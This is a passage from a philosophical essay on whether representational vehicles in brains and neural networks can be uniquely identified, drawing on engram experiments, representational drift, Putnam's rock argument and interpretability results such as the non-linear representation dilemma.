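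The example also shows that whether a detail matters is a fact about the system. Let C(s) be the coarse description of a detailed state s, and let do(s) be an intervention that puts the system into that state. Ignoring the remaining detail is safe, as far as some effect E is concerned, if

P(E | do(s)) = P(E | do(s′)) whenever C(s) = C(s′)

A coarse description passes this test if all the states it covers make the effect equally likely. Egan's adder passes, since 1.7 volts and 2.3 volts have the same results. Firing rate passes for the cell that adds up spikes but fails for the cell that detects close pairs. A realist can therefore accept that all re-identification involves coarse-graining and still say that some ways of coarse-graining are correct. Mace's best response is the one she gives about manipulation, that nobody can yet intervene so precisely in a brain.

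### Three candidates for a memory trace

An *engram* is the physical trace that learning leaves in the brain and that the brain later uses for recall. Neuroscientists have looked for engrams among molecules, *synapses* (the connections between neurons) and groups of neurons. In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace raises the same two difficulties for these candidates that she found in the case of the frog.

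She calls the problem of vague boundaries *vehicle indefinity*. If researchers add a few neurons to a group they have identified, they may be describing the same engram more accurately or picking out a different one. Researchers who study synapses tend to ask which processes matter for memory, and seldom which particular synapses hold a given memory. Molecular proposals range from types of RNA to chemical changes that affect how genes work, but none specifies which sequences or genes would carry a particular memory.

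*Vehicle disjunctivism* is the problem that several different things could each be what carries a representation's content. Researchers who coarse-grain an engram, defining it by the percentage of neurons active in some region, can identify "the same" engram in many animals even if its boundaries are vague. But this doesn't rule out any of the candidates. Activating those neurons also affects synapses and molecules, so the experiment doesn't show which of these carries the content.

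The main method for studying groups of neurons is to tag the cells that are active while an animal learns and control them later with light. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) describe an early version in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*. They used mice whose recently active neurons make a light-sensitive channel, and a drug in the animals' food blocked this except around the time of training. About 6% of the cells in the region they studied were active then. After mice had been shocked in one box, light on their tagged cells made the mice freeze, a sign of fear, in another box where nothing bad had happened. Activating the tagged cells had no such effect in mice that had not been shocked.

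That method tags every cell that is active over minutes or hours. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) used a faster method that tags a cell only if blue light reaches it while its calcium level is high, as happens when a neuron is very active. This let them tag cells in part of the hippocampus during selected moments of training. The next day, they put some mice in a neutral box and activated the tagged cells. They put other mice back in the training box and silenced the tagged cells.

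| When the tagged cells were active | Effect of activating them | Effect of silencing them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first shock | No increase in freezing (12 mice) | No significant decrease (12 mice) |
| During shocks | More freezing (8 mice) | Less freezing (4 mice) |
| While the mouse froze | More freezing (14 mice) | Less freezing (6 mice) |
| While the mouse was not freezing | No increase in freezing (8 mice) | No significant decrease (7 mice) |

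Two more tests suggest that the effects depended on memory. Mice that receive a shock the moment they enter a box don't learn to fear the box, and activating their shock cells did not make them freeze. Mice also freeze by instinct at a threat overhead, and activating the cells tagged during this freezing had no effect either.

The cells active before the first shock are a useful case for anyone who identifies vehicles by causal role. When Pouget and colleagues silenced this part of the hippocampus before the first shock, the mice remembered less the next day. The activity therefore helped cause the memory. But activating the same cells later did not bring the memory back, so activity can evidently help form a memory without carrying it.

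Even this careful experiment leaves the boundaries vague. In nine other mice, Pouget and colleagues recorded activity without tagging any cells, and found that the groups active at different moments of training shared only about 1% of their cells on average. Shock cells and freezing cells are therefore nearly separate groups, and activating either is enough to produce fear. They could be two vehicles or two parts of one vehicle. One reason to distinguish them is that the mice kept freezing after the light went off only if it had activated freezing cells. But freezing is a crude measure and can't show whether the two groups carry the same content.

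More surprisingly, all four groups were about equally active when the mice remembered the box naturally. The freezing cells differed in that pairs of them still tended to be active together, as they had during training. The vehicle might therefore be a pattern of coordinated activity, which a list of the cells involved would leave out.

Timing matters in other experiments too. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* describes earlier findings that tagged cells in one part of the hippocampus bring back a memory when light activates them 20 times a second, while tagged cells in another part and in the prefrontal cortex respond better to activation 4 times a second. Identifying an engram only by its cells ignores this difference. The cells for a single memory are also spread over many regions, so it is unclear where one engram ends.

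### Can experiments choose among the candidates?

Experiments have made some progress on whether synapses or groups of cells store a memory. Tomás Ryan, working in Susumu Tonegawa's group, gave mice a drug that blocks protein production right after they learned to fear a box. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, the drug prevented the lasting strengthening of synapses, and the mice later behaved as if they had forgotten. But shining light on the tagged cells still brought the memory back, so the strengthened synapses were apparently not its only trace.

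But this does not show that the trace is just a group of cells. *What is memory?* proposes that learning also creates a new pattern of connections, which could survive even if those connections were no stronger than usual. It also cites an experiment in which weakening synapses in the amygdala, an area involved in fear, impaired a learned fear response, and strengthening them again restored it. So the pattern of connections might store the memory, while their strength determines whether an ordinary cue can retrieve it. Ryan's experiment counts against one candidate for the trace and leaves a more precise one, as a realist would hope.

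Some of the candidates may not be rivals, since candidates with different roles can all be real. Colaço and Najenson, in *Where memory resides*, argue that we must first establish what molecular and synaptic models are each meant to explain. Rugg and Renoult (2025), in *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*, distinguish latent memory representations from active ones. On their account, engrams in the hippocampus encode patterns of activity in the cortex, and those patterns represent the remembered episode when they are active. Andonovski, in *Engrams as Mental Files*, likewise places a stable index in the hippocampus, within a larger structure, and treats the whole engram as a discrete thing, like a file.

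Where there is a real rivalry, experimenters need to know how specifically each candidate controls recall. *Engrams and causal specificity* (2025) proposes measuring this by how much setting a candidate reduces our uncertainty about which memory an animal retrieves. If V is the candidate, which an experimenter sets at random, and M is the memory retrieved, a natural measure is

H(M) − H(M | do(V))

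where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose an animal has four memories and retrieves each equally often, so that H(M) is 2. If setting V settles which memory it retrieves, V scores 2 bits. A drug that makes the animal more alert might improve all four memories equally, and it would score 0, although it affects recall.

This measure could separate an engram from background conditions, but it can't separate two candidates that every available intervention changes together. Interventions that use light often have this problem. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* warns that stimulating tagged cells also changes the excitability of untagged neurons nearby, so an improvement in memory may not be due to the tagged cells alone. Rival candidates therefore limit what present evidence can show. Better tools have already reduced this limit, since Pouget and colleagues could distinguish groups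 of cells that earlier methods would have tagged together.

### Neurons that change while the behaviour stays the same

Representations are also hard to re-identify over time because neurons can change what they respond to even after an animal has finished learning. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues published recordings of hundreds of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation. The recordings came from mice that had learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right according to a visual cue. Many neurons were active only at certain places in the maze. Of the neurons most strongly tuned to location, 60% changed their tuning within two weeks and 80% within 30 days, while the mice performed as well as before. Neuroscientists call this *representational drift*.

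If the vehicle for "I am near the junction" is activity in a particular set of neurons, the mouse seems to replace it every few weeks. Realists can answer that the vehicle is a pattern across the population, which may stay the same while its parts change. Suppose a later cell works out the mouse's location by adding the activities of two neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
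| Day 1, halfway along | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Day 1, at the end | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Day 15, halfway along | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Day 15, at the end | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On day 1, only neuron 1 responds to location, and by day 15 neuron 2 responds more strongly. The sum of their responses hasn't changed, so the later cell would respond the same way. In general, drift doesn't change the response of a cell with fixed weights w if each change Δz in the population's activity satisfies w·Δz = 0.

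*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) tested how far this is true of Driscoll's recordings. It used a *linear decoder*, which estimates a quantity such as the mouse's position from a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. With weights fitted to a single day, the average error in position was about 47 centimetres, compared with about 150 by chance. The further a day was from the one used for fitting, the worse these decoders did. But a single set of weights fitted to all the days together recovered position, speed and direction of view with reasonable accuracy in all four mice analysed.

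This single decoder did much better than it would have if the neurons had drifted at random, so something seems to constrain the drift. That is good evidence for a stable pattern across the population. However, the decoder was less accurate than the decoders for single days, so some of the drift did disturb the pattern. Rule and colleagues calculated that a later cell could compensate by changing its weights by about 12–25% between sessions. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows that such adjustment is easier if neurons change in occasional jumps, and that real drift does not look like a steady accumulation of small random changes.

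The population-level reply has a weakness that helps the pragmatist. Rule and colleagues found their stable pattern by choosing weights afterward, using every day's recordings and the mouse's true position. They showed that later brain areas could read the population this way, but not that any area does. Many different sets of weights also worked about equally well on any one day. If later cells do keep adjusting, the relation between the population and its readers may be what persists. Researchers would then have to re-identify the vehicle by its causal role, because no pattern of activity would stay fixed.

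Drift may also be less of a threat than Driscoll's figures suggest. Neurons drift more in some parts of the brain than in others. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reports that neurons in the prefrontal cortex kept significantly similar tuning to location over 24 days. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* argues that animals change how they take in the same scene, so some apparent drift may come from those changes rather than from changes in the code.

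### Does a choice of grain make vehicles unreal?

Egan's comparison with genes is the most persuasive reply to Mace. Molecular biologists group structures as genes by their power to produce proteins, and ignore some of their physical and chemical differences. This gives no reason to think that genes are unreal. In the same way, neuroscientists can ignore differences between neural states that play the same part in a cognitive process. The reply is right about coarse-graining in general, provided the omitted details make no difference to what the description explains.

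However, Egan requires the theory that groups the states to be well confirmed. Mace argues that no theory of neural vehicles yet meets this condition, so the two disagree less than they appear to. Mace describes the indeterminacy as a shortcoming in our knowledge, and such a shortcoming only weakly supports her suggestion that we become pragmatists about vehicles.

A pragmatist could correctly answer that investigators still choose which effects to explain, and that a different choice would make different details relevant. The two cells that respond differently to the same spikes are an example. But each cell responds as it does whether or not anyone studies it, so once an investigator has chosen a cell, the system determines which details of the spikes are relevant.

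Realism would still face a problem if rival groupings explained the same effect at the same level of detail. This problem mostly doesn't arise for genes, because biologists can use the same gene to predict the results of many different experiments. For neural vehicles, the evidence so far rules out some candidates, such as the cells active before the first shock, but more than one remains.

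## Does a causal role single out one set of vehicles?

Present experiments on brains leave several candidates for the same vehicle, but better experiments might rule out all but one. Even if we knew every cause and effect in a system, including those in circumstances that never arise, more than one set of its states might still fill the roles that a psychological theory describes. Lewis thought it reasonable to hope that only one set would. Objections to this view began with an argument about rocks and now include a theorem about neural networks.

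Uniqueness could fail in two ways. Several algorithms might fit the same system, leaving the roles of its states unclear. Or, as with Lewis's doubly occupied roles, one algorithm might fit several sets of states in the same system, so it would be unclear which set contains the vehicles.

### A rock that runs any program

A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. A simple traffic light, for example, goes from green to amber to red and back to green. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object runs every finite automaton.

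Consider a rock over six seconds. Heat and radiation keep disturbing its particles, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states at successive seconds r₁ to r₆, and group them like this:

- **green**: r₁ or r₄
- **amber**: r₂ or r₅
- **red**: r₃ or r₆

The rock then goes through the states of the traffic light in the right order. The same recipe works for any other automaton over any finite period, so rocks would have minds if running the right program were enough for having one. Shagrir writes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that Putnam offered a proof that the recipe works for every ordinary object open to outside influences, and that the philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar.

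Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument relies on too weak a standard for running a program. The grouping covers only the states the rock actually went through. If someone had warmed the rock slightly after two seconds, it would have entered a state outside every group, and we would have no reason to expect "red" next. A real traffic light would still turn red after amber on a warmer day. Chalmers therefore required the match to hold also in circumstances that did not arise.

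A clock and a dial could meet this requirement too easily. Suppose the dial stays where it is set and the clock advances reliably. We can let each dial position stand for a different starting state of the automaton, and let the clock's successive readings stand for the states that should follow it. The match then holds for every starting state, although the device only keeps time. Chalmers therefore also required a separate part for each of the program's values, with matching causal relations among the parts. Neither the clock and dial nor an ordinary rock has such parts.

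In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejected Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. This objection has less force for vehicles than it may have in debates about consciousness, because we posit vehicles to explain behaviour causally.

### One device, two logic gates

Chalmers's conditions rule out the claim that a rock runs every program, but they still allow one system to run more than one program. Shagrir's example is an electrical device with two inputs and one output. If both inputs are between 5 and 10 volts, so is the output. If both are below 2.5 volts, the output is between 0 and 2.5. In every other case, the output is between 2.5 and 5.

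Call these three bands high, low and middle. To treat the device as a logic gate, we have to sort the voltages into 0s and 1s. High is clearly 1 and low is clearly 0, but the middle band could go with either:

| Inputs | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
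| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If the middle band counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If the middle band counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. The causal facts are the same under both descriptions, and both treat the same three wires as separate components and hold for every possible pair of input voltages.

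Taken on its own, the device seems to have three types of state, and the two gates are just coarser descriptions of it. But if we posit a state meaning "yes", we still have to specify whether the middle band belongs to it. The next component in the circuit may settle this. If the output wire leads to a lamp that lights above 5 volts, only the high band turns it on, and the device works as an AND gate for that lamp. If the lamp lights above 2.5 volts, the device works as an OR gate. So we can sometimes choose between the groupings by counting effects on later components as part of the causal role. We can't do this if both lamps are attached, or if the next component is another device of the same kind. With both lamps, though, the two groupings need not conflict, just as the groupings for sap and height did not conflict in the plant network.

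### A circuit with a missing variable

The rival groupings of Shagrir's device at least divide up the voltages on particular wires. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that seems to lack a certain variable, but re-describing the circuit supplies it.

The task is again to compare the two pairs, and the algorithm is the earlier one, with B₁ for whether the shapes match, B₂ for whether the faces match and C for the answer. The new circuit has two different inner variables. D₁ is 1 if the shapes match. D₂ depends directly on all four items and is 1 if the right answer is "alike". The output C just copies D₂. No variable holds the information that the faces match, but we can define one:

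B₁ = D₁, and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

| Shapes | Faces | D₁ | D₂ | B₂ (are D₁ and D₂ equal?) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | alike |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 0 | not alike |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 1 | not alike |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 | alike |

The re-description is one-to-one, because we can also work out D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂. And each intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the circuit:

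- To set B₂ to 1, make D₂ copy D₁.
- To set B₂ to 0, make D₂ take the opposite value to D₁.
- To set B₁ to 1, fix D₁ at 1 and make D₂ equal to 1 exactly when the faces match.
- To set B₁ to 0, fix D₁ at 0 and make D₂ equal to 1 exactly when the faces differ.

The circuit then always gives the output the algorithm would give. For instance, if B₂ is 1, both output "alike" exactly when the shapes match. The circuit therefore implements the algorithm, if the definition of causal abstraction allows such re-descriptions.

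Many people would still deny that the circuit represents whether the faces match. D₂ already contains the answer, so we learn about the faces only by working backwards from the answer and the shapes. It is harder to say which requirement the circuit fails. We can't reject the supposed vehicle for being a relation between two variables, because so was the vehicle in the hand-built network, where the faces matched exactly when units 3 and 4 had equal activations. The way we have to intervene is a better reason for suspicion. In the hand-built network, an experimenter could change B₂ by setting units to fixed values. Here the experimenter has to give D₂ a new rule, which changes how the circuit works as well as its state. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the vehicle in such a case is less concrete than a set of points in state space, and that we have to understand it through the operations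 that make the circuit represent something.

### A theorem about alignment maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such re-descriptions exist for almost any network. Their *alignment map* is a reversible function that turns each layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. To intervene, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one coordinate with its value for another input, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network.

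The theorem concerns interventions of this type, which use only values that some input can produce. If an alignment map may be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs.** One could put all possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of finite texts and of digital images.
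2. **No lost information.** Different inputs put each layer into different states.
3. **Reachable answers.** In every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some state that makes the network clearly prefer that answer.
4. **Enough room.** Each variable in the algorithm can have a unit of its own, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
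5. **Success.** The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof in effect builds a look-up table. Suppose there are only four inputs, one for each row of the last table, and a layer has two units. The algorithm computes its answer from the shapes and B₂, its only inner variable. We can number the inputs from 1 to 4 and choose an alignment map that gives input 1 the coordinates (1, 1), input 2 the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate alone then identifies the input. We can read B₂ from the first coordinate, where 1 and 3 mean that the faces match and 2 and 4 mean that they differ. The second coordinate belongs to no variable and keeps a record of the original input.

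Suppose we run the network on input 1, in which both pairs match, but take the first coordinate from input 2, in which the faces differ. This gives (2, 1), a combination that no input produces. Given differing faces and matching shapes, the algorithm would answer "not alike". The alignment map has not yet assigned any activations to (2, 1), so we can assign a pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. If we do the same for the other eleven mixed combinations, the network will pass every test, however it actually solves the task.

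With infinitely many inputs, the map has to give each state the layer can reach a different number on every coordinate. This is possible because the reachable states can be put in a list, and no list can contain all the real numbers. The mixed combinations can also be put in a list. By the third assumption, for each combination, some pattern of activations clearly produces the answer it needs, and so do all the patterns in a small region around it. No list can contain every pattern in such a region, so there is always an unused one to assign.

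The map therefore performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain, because we had to work out the algorithm's answer ourselves to choose a pattern for (2, 1). The numbering was also arbitrary, so the same method yields infinitely many sets of vehicles for a single algorithm in one layer, and uniqueness fails in both possible ways.

Putnam's grouping of the rock's states was also a list made to fit, but it failed as soon as anything unexpected happened. The map in the theorem, by contrast, gives the right results under intervention. A follower of Chalmers could object that the map's coordinates are not physically separate components. That objection would block the theorem, but a rule strict enough to forbid all re-description would also exclude the trained network that matched the algorithm only after a rotation.

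### Looking for the maps in practice

A proof that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on real networks and measured, on new test cases, how often the network gave the same answer as the algorithm after an intervention. The tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would match the algorithm about 50% of the time.

The first experiment used a version of the task about matching pairs and a network with three hidden layers of sixteen units. One algorithm computed whether each pair matched, another did so only for the first pair, and a third stored the first item. Flexible non-linear maps fitted the first two algorithms almost perfectly in every layer.

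Even when they gave the network random weights without training it, the best of five attempts to fit the algorithm that compares both pairs scored over 80%. The theorem doesn't predict this, because an untrained network cannot do the task and so breaks the fifth assumption. For the same reason, the match can hardly reveal how the network solves the task.

The algorithm that stored the first item stayed near 50% even with the non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues compared the states produced by 1,280,000 inputs and found no two alike, so the network had kept the information, as the second assumption requires. It kept it in very small differences between states. In the third layer, the closest states were about 0.0003 apart when the inputs agreed on which pairs matched, and about 0.015 apart when they disagreed. A map would have to magnify those tiny differences to recover the first item exactly.

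The effect of training set size supports the same explanation. A trained map could fit over 99% of the interventions in a training set of 1,000, but no more than about 55% in a set of 1,280,000. The map in the proof can have a separate entry for every case, whereas a trained map has a limited size and has to capture a pattern that covers many cases. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites these difficulties as evidence that the required maps are hard to learn, which is true for this algorithm but not for the other two.

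A further experiment is more troubling for vehicle realism, because the researchers knew which algorithm they had put into the network. The input was three pairs of items. Let P, Q and R say whether each pair matches. The network had to compute

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

which always has the same value as

Q and (P or R)

These formulas suggest two algorithms with different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that particular units in its second layer carried one algorithm's intermediate values, "P and Q" and "Q and R". When they tested the other algorithm on that layer, it scored only about 75% with single units or rotations, but almost as well as the built-in algorithm with non-linear maps. When they built in the other algorithm instead, non-linear maps fitted both perfectly. If there is ever a fact about which intermediate values a network represents, there is one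 here, and a test that allows any reversible map does not detect it.

The results for language models were even more extreme. Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" with the name of the other person. The algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second. Non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps could align the algorithm with them too. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start.

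### Counting the rivals in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answer becomes unique when we give up the strange maps and return to ordinary units. They examined networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They sorted the activations of units, or of groups of units, into 0s and 1s, without rotating or otherwise mixing them.

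They looked for *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly without the rest, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In a separate search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for units that matched the algorithms' variables under every intervention they tested. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

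As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four functions.

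These counts probably exaggerate the number of true rivals. If one layer passes a value to the next, a search will find the same variable in both layers, but these are two vehicles at successive moments, and both can be real. A network may also contain redundant parts that can each do the whole job. The circuit search is also weak evidence because a part that can compute XOR on its own may not be the part that produces the answer when the whole network is running.

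The perfect fit of two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they involve different intermediate steps and both passed the interventions without being re-described. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest explanation did not single one out either. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful explanation.

### Asking for explanations that generalise

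Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's liberal consequence. On their view, a network implements any algorithm that fits it under some re-description, because the re-description lets us control the network according to the algorithm. But an implementation may explain very little. A good explanation should help us predict what the system will do with new inputs and how it will change if it learns more.

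Further learning could distinguish the circuit with the missing variable from a system that has a separate variable for whether the faces match, even though the two give the same answers now. Suppose that a learner sometimes hears the word "same" instead of seeing two faces. The system with the separate variable needs only a new connection from the word to that variable. In the circuit, the word would have to make D₂ copy D₁, which requires a connection that also takes account of the shapes. We would therefore expect the two systems to learn at different rates.

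Some evidence suggests that generalisation can separate real vehicles from artificial ones. In the language-model experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could not find a successful map for the untrained model, although non-linear maps still scored perfectly for the trained one. We would hope for this result if training had given the model a general way to keep track of who gives and who receives.

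However, success on new inputs of the same kind is too weak a test. The score of over 80% on the small untrained network came from inputs that the map had not seen, and so did the near-perfect scores for the algorithm that nobody had built in.

This reply does not rely on causal role alone, because it adds a condition on the description to the conditions on causes and effects. A state's causal role does include its effects in circumstances that have not yet arisen, but the theorem covers every input in the list, so a perfect map exists for the new names as well as the old ones. The map that failed was one that researchers had fitted to only some of the names. Whether such a map works for the others depends partly on the network, and partly on which maps we consider and how we train them. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that causal role is not enough for explanations of this sort. They also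 tie good explanation to the aims of the people who want it, which brings back some of the pragmatism that vehicle realists hope to avoid.

### Allowing only natural mappings

Realists may prefer to rule out the artificial maps by requiring vehicles to be natural states. "r₁ or r₄" is hardly a natural property of a rock, and a table that assigns a separate pattern of activations to every combination of coordinates is hardly a natural way to describe a network. Under this requirement, neither Putnam's argument nor the theorem would apply.

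This reply is attractive because we need something like it elsewhere in science. But an unnatural grouping can have exactly the causes and effects that a theory requires, so the reply needs an account of what is natural in addition to causal role. One option is to appeal to what the rest of the system can respond to. A unit in the next layer adds up weighted activations, so it responds directly to some groupings of states and not to others. The restriction would then rest on causal facts about the network's own parts, and would exclude groupings that only an outside investigator could use.

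Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a similar restriction. They hold that a network must match an algorithm to implement it, but that a match does not guarantee implementation. They ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to identify it, and compare the networks' internal states using only linear transformations. They tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list, and two counted its members. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high agreement scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. A restricted comparison can evidently detect differences that unrestricted maps would hide, but it does not identify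 which of the networks' states are the vehicles.

Naturalness is less helpful against the simpler rivals, so a restriction on mappings can remove the wildest candidates and still leave several. In Shagrir's device, "above 5 volts" is no more natural than "above 2.5 volts". Many explanations of the XOR networks used only the activations of ordinary units. The re-description of the circuit with the missing variable needs only an equality check, which the algorithm itself also uses.

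### Letting content choose the vehicles

Some philosophers reverse the order of explanation by first establishing what a system's states represent and then using those contents to decide how to group the states. Shagrir has defended such a view, and it deals well with the voltage device. Suppose each input comes from a smoke detector in a separate room, which sends a high voltage for thick smoke, a middle voltage for a little smoke and a low voltage for none. If the system's job is to report whether there is smoke in at least one room, the middle band belongs with the high one, and the device is an OR gate. If its job is to report whether there is thick smoke in both rooms, the middle band belongs with the low one, and the device is an AND gate. Shea's blob device, which multiplied or added depending on its use, works the same way.

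This reply explicitly abandons the claim that causal role alone singles out one set of vehicles, at least if causal role includes only what happens inside the system. It also requires an independent account of content, because someone who thinks that a state's content comes entirely from its causal role cannot use content to choose between groupings with the same role.

Even with an independent account, the reply works best at the edges of a system, where states connect fairly directly to the world. Sutter and colleagues' theorem already takes the inputs and outputs as fixed, so the dispute is about the states in between. Even if everyone agrees that one input is a picture of a smiling face and that one output means "alike", any algorithm for the task will still fit.

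For those states, an appeal to information is too weak, because in the proof of the theorem every coordinate carries complete information about the input. An appeal to evolution or learning looks more promising, but it does not single out a state by itself. We might say that a state represents matching faces because training preserved it for helping to compare them. But training acts on weights, and the same weight changes will have preserved every re-description of the states those weights produce. To say that training preserved one of them and not another, we would already need a reason to treat it as the state that helped with the comparison.

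## Can data be told apart from processing in a network that keeps changing?

In the program that adds tax to a price, the price is data and the addition is a process. In a network, it is natural to treat activations as data and weights as processing, but in a system that keeps changing, one state can be both, even if it is a single bit.

### One bit with two descriptions

Suppose a device stores one bit, x, and receives another bit, u, at each step. Its next state is x XOR u, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same:

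| Stored x | Incoming u | Next x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can describe x as data and u as an instruction, where 0 means "keep the stored bit" and 1 means "flip it". We can also describe u as data and x as an instruction, where 0 means "pass the incoming bit on" and 1 means "invert it". Both descriptions fit every row of the table and every intervention on either bit, because swapping x and u in the formula doesn't change the result. Neither description needs an artificial grouping of states like the one Putnam used for the rock.

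As with Shagrir's voltage device, the surroundings may make one description more natural. If x controls a lamp on a staircase, and u is 1 whenever someone presses a button, then u is a command and x records whether the lamp is on. But the same device could decode secret messages. The sender XORs each bit of the message with the bit before it, and the receiver undoes this by XORing each incoming bit with the last bit it decoded. If the receiver starts from 0 and the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 arrive, it decodes 1, 1, 0, 1. Here u is the data and x is the key, and each decoded bit becomes the key for the next one.

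It doesn't help to point out that x persists between steps while u comes and goes, since a stored instruction persists too.

Some devices have a definite controller. For example, a memory cell has two inputs, d and w. When w is 1 the cell stores d, and when w is 0 it keeps the value it already has. Exchanging d and w changes how the cell behaves, so it is a causal fact that w controls the storage and d supplies what is stored. The XOR device lacks this asymmetry because it behaves the same when its inputs are exchanged.

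The choice between the two descriptions matters less for identifying vehicles than it may seem, because x and u are separate states with particular effects under both. The descriptions differ over whether each state reports how things are or directs what happens next, which is a question about content. Many philosophers count instructions as representations, and Ruth Millikan argued that simple signals often report and direct at once. On such a view, x and u could both be vehicles under either description. The example is a problem only for those who hold that representations are what processes operate on and never part of the process.

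### A state that helps choose the next operation

In a *recurrent network*, activations feed back into the units that produced them. If h is the list of activations at one step, u is the new input, and W and U are fixed weights, the next activations are

f(Wh + Uu)

where f is some simple function, such as replacing negative totals with 0. The present state h is the result of the last step and an input to the next, and it also affects what the network does with u. We can see this by building the XOR device from two such units:

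- unit 1: x − u
- unit 2: u − x
- next x: the sum of the two activations

Let u take any value from 0 to 1. If x is 0, only unit 2 can be active, and the result rises with u. If x is 1, only unit 1 can be active, and the result falls as u rises. So x determines which route u takes and whether u raises or lowers the result. If u is instead fixed at 0 or 1 and x varies, u does the same for x. A programmer would call this a branch, but here the activations that travel along the routes also determine which route is used.

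*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a way to separate data from mechanisms in large trained networks. It splits each table of weights into simple components, each of which reads information along one direction in the activations and writes it along another. A measure of whether each component matters for the word being processed depends on the activations, so the data help determine which mechanisms are active. Data and mechanisms can still be told apart, but only because the weights are fixed, which keeps the components the same from one word to the next.

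### Slow weights and fast activations

Speed is the most familiar dividing line. Let x stand for the activations and w for the weights, and suppose they change at the rates

dx/dt = f(x, w) and dw/dt = εg(x, w)

where ε is a small number. Over a short period, w hardly changes, so we can treat it as a fixed rule for how x changes. Over a longer period, w is one more variable. The ratio of the two speeds is a fact about the system, and if it is a million to one the distinction will be useful for almost any purpose. If the speeds are similar, it gives no reason to call one quantity data and the other processing.

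Weights and activations also play the same role in a connection, which multiplies one by the other and passes on the product. XOR is also multiplication if we write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. In either case, one factor could be the signal and the other the setting that scales it, so we can only distinguish them by how fast they change or what else they are connected to.

We also can't tell what is stored from what is passing through by how quickly it changes. A unit that has settled into an attractor can keep its activation indefinitely, while a change in the strength of a synapse may last only a second.

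### Working memory

Working memory, which keeps information available for a few seconds, is a good test because the brain might hold the information in either kind of state. The traditional view is that neurons hold it by continuing to fire. In an experiment that Shintaro Funahashi and colleagues published in 1989, monkeys saw a cue for half a second, usually in one of eight places, waited 1 to 6 seconds, and then looked where it had been. Of 288 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, 87 changed their firing during the wait, and 79% of those did so only for cues in certain directions.

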